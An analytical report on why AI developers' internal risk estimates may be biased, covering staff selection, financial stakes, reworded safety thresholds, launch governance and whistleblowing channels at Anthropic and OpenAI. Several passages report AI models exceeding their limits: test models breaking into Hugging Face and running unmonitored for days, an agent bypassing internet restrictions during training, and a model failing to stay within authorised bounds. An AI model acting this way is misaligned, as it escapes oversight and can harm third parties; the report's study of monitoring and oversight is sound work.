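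Anthropic attracts people partly through its reputation for caution. Amodei writes that many recruits chose the company because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, Axios reported that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. An anonymous candidate said they would not be happy, though that account is unverified.

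Such hiring selects for people who think that AI is dangerous and that the company handles the danger well. Suppose a company had 400 candidates, with 100 holding both opinions, 100 holding only the first, 100 holding only the second, and 100 holding neither. It might hire 60 of those who hold both, 20 who think only that the company is careful, 20 who hold neither opinion, and 10 who think only that AI is dangerous, since few of that group would want the job. Half of the candidates held each opinion, but 64% of the 110 recruits think AI is dangerous and 73% think the company is careful. A survey of the recruits would therefore find more alarm about AI and more confidence in the employer than a survey of all the candidates.

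Money may weaken this selection. Amodei has reportedly worried that large financial rewards could make it harder to keep employees committed to the mission, and a company whose shares have made people rich will also attract applicants without strong views on AI risk.

### "Better that a careful developer leads"

People who think AI might kill everyone often work for companies that build it. Many of them rely on an argument with four premises.

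One argument for working at an AI developer assumes that somebody will build extremely powerful AI soon, whether or not that company takes part. In his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but believe they have to do it themselves because nobody else will act responsibly. The assumption fails if developers can agree to slow down together.

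The argument also assumes that a developer has to be at or near the front to influence how AI development goes. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that Anthropic thought leading on safety required building advanced models, because theory and white papers were not enough. Amodei's example supports the assumption only in part. He says rivals adopt a practice once enough job candidates cite it as their reason for going elsewhere. That requires Anthropic to be an attractive employer, which it could perhaps be even if it were in second place.

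Another claim is that the company is more careful than its rivals. Employees have plenty of evidence about their own company but much less about the others, whose safety work is mostly confidential.

Finally, the company must not speed up the race so much that it cancels the benefit of taking part. Critics of Anthropic usually attack this premise, because a strong new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry.

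In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the careful company leads and 30% if a rival does, and the careful company has a 50% chance of leading. Its participation lowers the risk by 0.5 × (30 − 20) = 5 percentage points. If it also speeds up the race enough to add 3 points, the net benefit is 2 points, and an employee can reasonably stay. The net benefit would still be 2 points if the two risks were 60% and 70%. A very high estimate of the risk is therefore no reason to resign, as long as the risk is 10 points higher if the rival leads.

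However, the difference between the companies matters a great deal. If the employee decides that the rival's figure is only 24%, her participation removes 2 points of risk but adds 3, so it does harm. She can avoid that conclusion without playing down the danger of AI in general, by thinking worse of the rival or better of her own company's models.

This bias could affect published ratings, because Anthropic's risk reports estimate how much risk the company adds to what other developers already create. That added risk looks smaller when Anthropic's staff believe other companies' models are more dangerous.

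### Ivan Vendrov and Shaya Zarkesh

Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic from Google in 2022, when the company was small, and left in April 2023. According to NDTV's account of his essay *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, he came to doubt that commercial work such as automating customer support served the mission, and that the company's approach to safety would work for stronger models. His colleagues had persuasive answers to these doubts. "I can't win any of the arguments," he wrote, and he concluded that he needed to work harder and find better evidence. After months of unhappiness, he resigned before any of his equity vested. He says he had not thought about the vesting.

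Someone in Vendrov's position can keep arguing, give in or leave. Giving in and leaving both reduce the number of doubters in the next survey, even if colleagues treat the doubter well. Vendrov describes leaders who could be open to criticism. But he held a junior role, reconstructed conversations from memory and warned readers not to generalize from his experience to the whole company. His doubts were about whether the work mattered, and he didn't accuse anyone of underestimating a model's risk.

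Shaya Zarkesh, who was more senior, joined Anthropic in October 2024 and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team. He quit in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (dated 26 November 2026 and updated on 1 December), he attributes the problem to good intentions. He believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But staff who trust their company more than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and he found that the bar for any decision that risked falling behind was very high.

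He also thinks Anthropic's justification gives it an "institutional incentive" to think badly of its competitors, since a kinder view would make its own speed harder to defend. Individuals face a similar pressure, he writes, because people who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work does harm. He says he recognised how much motivated reasoning he had done only after he left and talked with hundreds of people outside, including employees of other developers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, he now thinks he was also prejudiced against OpenAI's Sam Altman.

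Zarkesh's letter is the best first-person evidence that staff exaggerate the difference between their company and its rivals. It is weaker evidence about their risk ratings, because he doesn't identify any that were too low. People who have left also have a reason to believe they were right to leave, and the outsiders he talked to have biases too. He credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

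Amodei had already answered a similar criticism in October. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI had listed nine actions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's mission, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and the end of its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that risks were under control. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied with his own list, which included strict filters on biology questions, the delayed release of Mythos, support for a California AI safety law and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these required substantial sacrifices, although he thinks other considerations forced the company to act in several cases. Amodei's examples support the view that Anthropic is unusually careful, but they don't settle whether its staff overestimate how careful it is.

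Other departures had little to do with risk ratings. Mellogood left because of burnout and praised the company's dedication to its mission. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned in February 2026. He was proud of his work but feared that the "world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. People who leave for a better salary rarely publish essays about it, so public farewells probably exaggerate how often people leave for reasons of conscience.

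### The suspicion that insiders exaggerate

The opposite suspicion is that developers' staff overstate the danger. They could do so without being dishonest, because people who joined a company out of fear of AI will interpret ambiguous evidence with that fear in mind. Suppose two evaluators see a test result that is twice as likely if a model is dangerous as if it is safe. Before the test, one thought there was a 5% chance that the model was dangerous, and the other thought there was a 20% chance. If both update correctly, they arrive at about 10% and 33%. If a company hires only people like the second evaluator, its estimates will look alarmist to people like the first.

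Early Anthropic seems to have been full of people worried about AI's dangers. In 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose compared visiting the company to reviewing a restaurant whose kitchen staff only wanted to discuss food poisoning (quoted in Willison, 2023).

Others suspect a commercial motive. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A rule that cost every developer the same amount would burden Anthropic less than its smaller rivals. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). At that rate, a rule costing $50 million a year would take about 0.15% of its annual revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up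 that earns $100 million. Vishal Misra, a vice dean at Columbia University's engineering school, says in Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* that public fear gives the company leverage to get the regulation it wants. Anthropic replied that the steps it takes are necessary to keep models safe and out of adversaries' hands.

But a company can benefit from a rule that its staff sincerely believe in. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark "aren't faking it". He also cited Liron Shapira, a harsh critic of the company, who agreed that its employees are genuinely concerned but thinks that by building AI anyway they make it seem acceptable for anyone to do so.

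Anthropic's prospectus, written to sell shares, gives little support to the idea that the company sells itself through fear. It does list catastrophic or existential risks to society among the risk factors, which the Los Angeles Times columnist found extraordinary. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it played the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Coxon, too, wrote that executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press and voice their fears in private. A prospectus is an imperfect test, because the law requires companies to disclose risks and punishes exaggerated promises.

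A different objection concerns who spreads insiders' warnings. In *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter by amuseonx pointed out that three advocates at AI safety organisations shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes. Two of these organisations have received support from a fund associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone. The funding doesn't make Coxon's forecast less sincere, but such a network can affect which employees the public hears from. An engineer who resigned because she thought her colleagues worried too much would probably reach fewer people.

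Commercial motives should make staff alarmed about AI in general, rivals and models that anyone can download, but reassuring about their own products. The belief that a careful developer should lead the field has the same effect. Therefore, even if staff overstate the risk of AI as a whole, they may still understate the risk of the model they are about to launch.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

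In July 2026 employees of several frontier developers signed a public letter, known as "Pacing the Frontier", that called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,300 signatories, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

The letter is good evidence that having a financial stake in a developer doesn't silence everyone, since many of the signatories presumably hold shares whose value depends on fast progress. It also shows that not all worried employees resign, since the signatories still worked for the companies.

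The letter can't show how common the worry is. Its signatories work at several companies, and even if they all worked at Anthropic, they would make up only a quarter of its staff. Outsiders also can't assume that everyone who didn't sign disagreed, because some employees won't have seen the letter and others will have been afraid to sign it.

Signing was also easier than reporting that a particular model is too dangerous to release. If all developers slow down together, none falls behind the others, whereas a company that delays its own launch may lose customers to a rival. An employee could consistently sign the letter and the next day rate her company's new model "very low" risk, since signing didn't require her to give a probability or an opinion of a specific model.

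### Insiders compared with other experts

The insider estimates that people quote usually come from individuals, such as Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Fortune compared this with the 2022 *Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

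The similarity between Hubinger's figure and the 10% is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, partly because the researchers' estimates were not limited to his ten-year period. The survey had its own selection problem, since its 738 responses came from about 17% of the researchers it contacted. If half of those contacted were worried and the worried were twice as likely to reply, two thirds of the responses would have come from worried people. The survey also doesn't cleanly separate academics from company staff, because its respondents had published at major machine-learning conferences, and many such researchers work in industry.

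For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) sent 50 statements about what developers of highly capable AI should do to 92 experts at AI companies, universities and civil society organisations, and 51 replied. On average the experts agreed with every statement, and 98% supported risk assessments before launch and third-party audits. Company respondents agreed with the statements more, on average, than those from universities and civil society. This is some evidence against the idea that company staff care less about precautions, but the sample was small and hand-picked, and respondents were asked what companies should do, not how high the risk is.

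Insiders also differ among themselves. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well. If he is right, the same test results could produce a higher estimate at one company than at the other because of who works there. This is one researcher's impression, but a survey could check it by asking staff at each developer, and academics who use the same models, to estimate the chance that a named model will cause a defined harm within a fixed period. Asking everyone about rival companies' models as well would show whether staff trust their own company's models more than outsiders do.

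## Launch decisions, deadlines and the separation of roles inside a developer

A risk estimate protects the public only if somebody acts on it. At the large developers, the few people who decide on launches also influence the thresholds and the estimate, so pressure to launch can distort the thresholds and the estimate as well as the decision.

### Who decides at each company

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, sets out the same steps used in the Opus 4.6 decision. Staff draft the risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether development and launch can go ahead. The two officials then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The board and the Trust must approve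 a report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with other companies' models.

The job of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is unusually broad. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves launches, and receives reports that the company has broken its own rules, although staff can choose another recipient. Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic appointed to the post in 2024, is also one of its largest shareholders.

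Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In August 2026 OpenAI promised to revise the framework, but it doesn't appear to have published a new version. The most recent description of the process is OpenAI's November post on managing risk, which says that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, part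 of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. That wording leaves it unclear which decisions the group reviews.

It is also unclear who leads OpenAI's testing. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the company was looking for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the work among other teams to streamline the company before a stock-market listing. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

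Less is public about Google DeepMind. Its February 2025 framework made internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council, responsible for approving the company's response when a model reaches an early-warning threshold.

| Company | Who | Roles combined in one person or reporting line |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Proposes and interprets thresholds, approves risk reports, approves launches, receives reports of rule-breaking |
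| Anthropic | Chief executive | Runs the business, proposes threshold changes, approves risk reports, decides launches |
| OpenAI | Management | Runs the business, employs the testers and the advisory group, decides launches |
| Google DeepMind | Management and internal councils | Write the thresholds, test the models, approve the response to a warning |

### Less time for testing

The clearest admission that a deadline harmed testing comes from Anthropic, and the deadline was in its own safety policy. The first version of the policy required a full round of tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished a round three days late, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, and when testers do it poorly, the model can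 look safer than it is. The company also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step.

Since then, models have changed faster than staff can study them. Anthropic's team completed the main draft of its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 on 20 August 2025 and, after two rounds of review, finalised it on 26 October. By then Anthropic had two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which it said the report did not cover. In February, Anthropic (2026) described the same problem with laboratory trials of whether its models help people do biological work. It said the trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

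Suppose testers have time for 200 attacks on a model's safeguards and none succeeds. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%. If 2,000 attacks all failed, the limit would be 0.15%. Halving the testing time should therefore roughly double the highest success rate that staff can't rule out, but readers of the system card couldn't see that difference if they were told only that testers found no way through.

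Anthropic's current rules partly separate its detailed risk reports from launch dates. The reports come out on their own schedule, which gives their writers more time but also means that a model can launch before the fullest assessment of it exists. A model significantly more capable than its predecessors still gets its own published analysis.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic didn't think the errors posed significant risks with this model, but said that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. It did not attribute the errors to a launch date. The evidence that launch dates shorten testing is circumstantial, since companies rarely publish when testing began or what testers had to skip.

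### Thresholds that change while models are under assessment

Anthropic put five versions of its policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Three of them reworded a capability threshold that the February rewrite had introduced.

The February threshold for automated research referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. On 2 April Anthropic chose the first reading. Five days later it published its assessment of Mythos Preview. Staff who used the model had reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which, taken literally, would have crossed the threshold under the second reading.

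The original wording better fits the reading that Anthropic chose, and Redwood Research's doubts about the fourfold figure apply here too. But staff were already using Mythos Preview before its release, so the company may have known roughly what the survey would find when it settled the wording. The published dates can't show whether this influenced anyone.

In July Anthropic ruled out another reading of the threshold. If AI progress would have slowed to half of last year's pace without AI tools, and the tools kept it at last year's pace, they would have doubled its speed. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. It intends the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this has been difficult to pin down.

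The third rewording, in May, was the one that put models able to give "significant help" with novel weapons below the line.

A company can also change what a threshold requires. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, and it put ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month. It reasoned that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that risk.

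In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity, and critics said that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also operate on its own for long periods, and that it had not shown this ability. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) revisited the argument in July, after OpenAI models being tested had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Those models reportedly operated on their own for days.

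Each of these changes has a plausible defence, and never correcting a badly worded threshold would be worse. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer changed a threshold to correct it or because the change was convenient. A developer could help by settling the wording before it tests a model, or by publishing the result under both the old and the new wording whenever it changes a threshold.

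### Comparison with rivals

A company can also judge a model's risk against what other companies' models already make possible. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found a version of this comparison in the safety frameworks of at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published one. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that adopting its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but still allows itself to lower security for a model no more capable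 than publicly available models with weaker protection.

A developer can argue that strong filters on model B prevent little harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from model A. To use this argument, it has to know that its rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. Developers struggle to establish how capable and well protected even their own models are, and they keep much of their safety work confidential. Even if the comparison is right, weakening the filters could still add harm, because some harms grow with the number of users and somebody might combine two models to do what neither could do alone.

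Small increases in risk also accumulate. If six companies relax their safeguards in turn, and each raises total risk by 10%, an amount it considers small, the total rises by 77%. Williams and colleagues point out that no aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures on the grounds that a competitor had caused more deaths.

In February 2026, Anthropic made its rivals a central consideration in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Earlier versions had committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic promised that if ASL-3 safeguards were necessary but not ready, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels until they were.

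The new policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. If careless competitors are close behind, it does not commit to delay but says it would strongly consider pausing.

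Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. Models had come close to thresholds, but tests could not show whether they had passed them, so the public case that others should act was weak. Governments had moved slowly. And some safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for one company to achieve, since the think tank RAND had concluded that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, added that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, although people could easily think they were binding.

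This change weakens the developer's commitments, but it may also make its estimates more candid. In the earlier threshold example, staff shade their estimates when crossing a line would block a launch. If crossing it no longer blocks anything, they have less reason to report a number just below it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* makes a similar point about the new risk reports, which give Anthropic a way to tell the public that the industry's risk is unacceptably high while continuing its own development. But the candid estimate then protects people only if someone else acts on it.

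Requiring the board and the Trust to approve reports that rely on comparisons with rivals restores some of the difficulty of using those comparisons. The requirement applies when a comparison plays a "major role", but Anthropic hasn't specified who judges that. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer do, they decide when the board and the Trust get a vote.

### When the companies held back

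Developers sometimes slow down despite commercial pressure. In summer 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a method that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's new caution to the Hugging Face attack and to preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold.

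The intrusion at Hugging Face publicly exposed a failure in OpenAI's internal risk estimate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* acknowledges that Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody at OpenAI had been monitoring the model that escaped. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left out some training and tests that involved tools.

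The evidence about Astra came from OpenAI's own assessment. On 7 August, staff determined that the model might have critical capabilities and extended monitoring to all uses of it with tools. On 1 September, after further tests, the company announced that Astra did meet the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI insisted its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Because the breach and the findings about Astra came within weeks of each other, outsiders can't tell whether the findings alone would have been enough to stop the training. Monitoring alone takes up roughly 20% of the computing power it covers.

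In September an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during a training run. The company stopped the run and paused other work with tools on its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI reported the incident.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra later that month is the best evidence that an internal estimate can stop a launch. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). No public incident involving that model preceded the decision. In November OpenAI still listed it among the models that it holds back when it needs more time to meet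 its safety standards. But the decision came after two months of embarrassing disclosures, when managers had unusually strong reasons to listen to testers. It shows that internal tests can stop a launch at a company under scrutiny, but not that they would have done so in June.

Anthropic's record is also mixed. Internal assessments led it to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, while it was still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them, and to limit Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. But its pause in the summer of 2026 came after it discovered its models' break-ins, which it had looked for only because of the events at OpenAI. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

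The cases that reach the public are probably not typical. A company gets credit for announcing a pause after a scandal, but a team that delays a model for a month because of a bad test result may never mention it. Outsiders also don't hear of launches that went ahead over a tester's objection.

On 24 November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that researchers and executives at Anthropic and OpenAI were divided over whether to continue developing their most advanced models. Some researchers wanted a pause in training, and several workers doubted how seriously management took safety, according to Mint. Mint's account includes no reply from either company. Six days earlier OpenAI had said publicly that it was pacing its development and holding models back. The report shows that a single published rating can conceal serious disagreement among the people best placed to judge,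 though it doesn't show who is right about the unreleased models.

### What Anthropic's internal reviewers did

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team looks for weaknesses in the company's own safety arguments. It reviewed the pilot risk report on Opus 4, including the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and commented on whether the company should have removed them. Anthropic published the review with the report. Staff then edited the text, mainly to describe the existing situation more clearly rather than to add new safeguards.

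No launch depended on that report, because Anthropic had already determined that Opus 4 did not cross the threshold that would require such a report. The team had also written about the evidence behind that determination. Anthropic shared this document with METR but didn't include it in the published report. The public could therefore read the team's opinion of the report but not of the determination, which was the more consequential judgement.

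An internal team also criticised the Opus 4.6 evaluation before the decision, but the staff survey still had the flaws that METR later found. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the internal criticism, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers missed these flaws or raised them and were overruled by the decision-makers.

Under the current policy, internal criticism goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer with the report, and afterwards to the board and the Trust. Since April the writers may also use it to revise the report. This improves the report, but readers may no longer be able to tell what colleagues objected to. Publishing the criticism alongside the final text, as Anthropic did with the pilot, would solve this.

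### A reviewer with the same shares

An internal reviewer can catch mistakes that the estimate's writers overlooked. But she usually has the same employer and the same kind of shares as they do, and often the same friends. In the earlier algebra, a stake that leads the writer to report 0.05 when she believes 0.10 also leads a reviewer with the same belief and an equal stake to report 0.05, so averaging their reports still gives 0.05.

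Anthropic has set a stricter standard for outside reviewers. Its policy bars the reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their reporting line from having any financial interest in the company. The reviewers and those above them also may not have a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic. Almost no internal reviewer could meet those conditions. The Trust comes closest, but it receives the finished report and doesn't carry out its own tests.

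### Proposals for separating the roles

Jonas Schuett, who led the 2023 expert survey on best practices, has argued that frontier developers need an internal audit team. The auditors would work for the company but report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they examine. They could check whether a summary matches its survey, or whether the company ran all the planned tests. At Anthropic, they could compare the published "0 of 16" result with the original forms in an afternoon.

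Auditors' findings would depend on the question the board gives them. OpenAI's monitoring did not cover the model that attacked Hugging Face, but the company hadn't intended it to cover everything. Auditors might have found nothing wrong if they asked only whether staff followed the rules, but they would have had a good chance of finding the gap if they asked whether the safeguards assumed in the risk estimate were actually running. They would also be poorly placed to object when the board itself approves a more lenient threshold.

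Schuett has also proposed that AI developers adopt the "three lines of defence" model that banks use. In this model, the teams that build and launch the product manage its risks day to day, a separate risk department sets limits and monitors those teams, and internal auditors check both. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees how the company applies its rules, like a head of risk, but also approves launches. Under a strict version of the model, someone else would approve them.

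Three checks are much better than one only if they fail independently. If each misses a serious flaw 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If all three rely on the same staff survey, an error in the survey may lead them all to miss the same flaw, which moves the figure back towards 20%. Each group may also work less carefully because it assumes that the others will catch its mistakes. So giving one group its own tests and data may help more than adding another group that reads the same report.

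The strongest proposal is a reviewer with the power to block a launch. OpenAI said in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It isn't public whether the committee had any part in holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

A reviewer's financial stake in a launch can distort her estimates more when she has the power to block it. Suppose she would lose $200,000 if the launch were delayed, the threshold for an adverse report is a risk of 0.10, and she faces the earlier penalty of $10 million for inaccuracy. If management follows her advice only one time in ten, an adverse report costs her $20,000 on average, and she understates the risk when she believes it is between 0.10 and about 0.145. If an adverse report always stops the launch, it costs her the full $200,000, and she understates the risk when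 she believes it is between 0.10 and about 0.24. A company that gives an employee a veto should therefore pay her in cash, even if it pays its other evaluators in shares.

A reviewer without shares in the developer could be too quick to block a launch, because she loses nothing from a needless delay. Management can also get around a veto by replacing the person who holds it, unless the board controls the appointment.

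The default outcome when a risk is unresolved matters as much as who makes the decision. Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous. A similar launch rule would hold a model back until reviewers had accepted the risk estimate, so that running out of time would delay the launch instead of shortening the review. It would also cause more needless delays, particularly for thresholds that, by Anthropic's own account, existing tests cannot settle.

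## Formal channels for staff who disagree

If an engineer at an AI developer finds out that colleagues skipped a test the company's safety framework requires, she can report it, and an investigator can check the records to see whether she is right. But if her colleagues ran every test, followed every rule and rated the model's risk "very low", while she thinks "moderate" would be accurate, an investigator would find no violation.

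Staff may report a breach of the rules or a danger, which is whistleblowing, or they may dissent from an estimate by claiming that an official number or level is wrong, even if nobody has misbehaved. A whistleblower usually knows a fact that others have hidden or missed, and her report is still useful after the launch. A dissenter often has the same evidence as everyone else but reads it differently, so somebody competent has to weigh her reasons against the official ones. If the estimate informs a launch decision, this has to happen before the launch.

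Company policies and whistleblower laws mostly cover breaches and dangers. A dissenter can sometimes use them if she believes a low estimate hides a serious danger. But an employee who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 3% when the official figure is 1% may struggle to show either a breach or a hidden danger, even though her figure implies three times the expected harm.

### What the developers offer

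Anthropic's published channel is for reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can report anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't work under him. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. Anthropic promises to investigate, document its findings and protect the reporter from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including unsubstantiated ones. AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing in AI, points out that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under internal rules that it hasn't published.

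Anthropic's policy commits the company to "direct, candid, and informative" risk reports, so an employee could report a colleague who understated a risk on purpose. An honest rating that is too low doesn't break the policy, and an employee who disagrees with one would do better to use the internal feedback that Anthropic collects on each draft. At least 200 employees see the unredacted final report and could disagree with it, but the policy doesn't require the decision-makers to answer criticism or record a rival estimate. Outside reviewers receive the report, but the policy doesn't promise them the feedback.

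OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) covers more. Under it, staff can raise any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, including concerns about insufficient safeguards and emerging risks from new capabilities. This covers an employee who thinks a risk rating is too low, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate against her if she reasonably believes that the matter needs more attention.

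OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than misconduct. If an employee reports misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days. If an employee reports a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter or escalate it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI doesn't consider this a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it.

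Suppose a tester tells the Safety Advisory Group that a model's safeguards fail 5% of the time, and the group considers her estimate but settles on 1%. If she then uses the formal channel, the compliance team can truthfully conclude that the right people had the information they needed. That is understandable, since compliance officers can hardly re-estimate the failure rate themselves, but nobody has answered her objection that 1% is too low.

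Other developers disclose less. AIWI noted in its review of OpenAI's whistleblowing policy that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published theirs. Google has a public code of conduct for its whole workforce, and Meta summarises its internal whistleblower policy in its code of conduct.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers twice a year. The company survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, included 16 questions about whistleblowing. Five of the nine graded companies returned the survey, but only Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI answered those questions. Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Z.ai skipped them, stating that nothing had changed since the previous year.

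Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all replied that their whistleblowing staff can investigate senior managers and bring in outside experts without asking permission. All three accept reports about pressure to compromise safety standards, and about credible safety concerns even when no policy has been broken. Anthropic and Meta also accept reports about misleading statements to outsiders about what a model can do, but OpenAI did not select that option. This omission matters for risk estimates because a system card that understates a danger misleads outsiders. Only Anthropic reported having AI experts on its whistleblowing team.

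The questionnaire did not list disagreement with an official risk estimate as an option, so the answers can't show how the companies would treat such disagreement.

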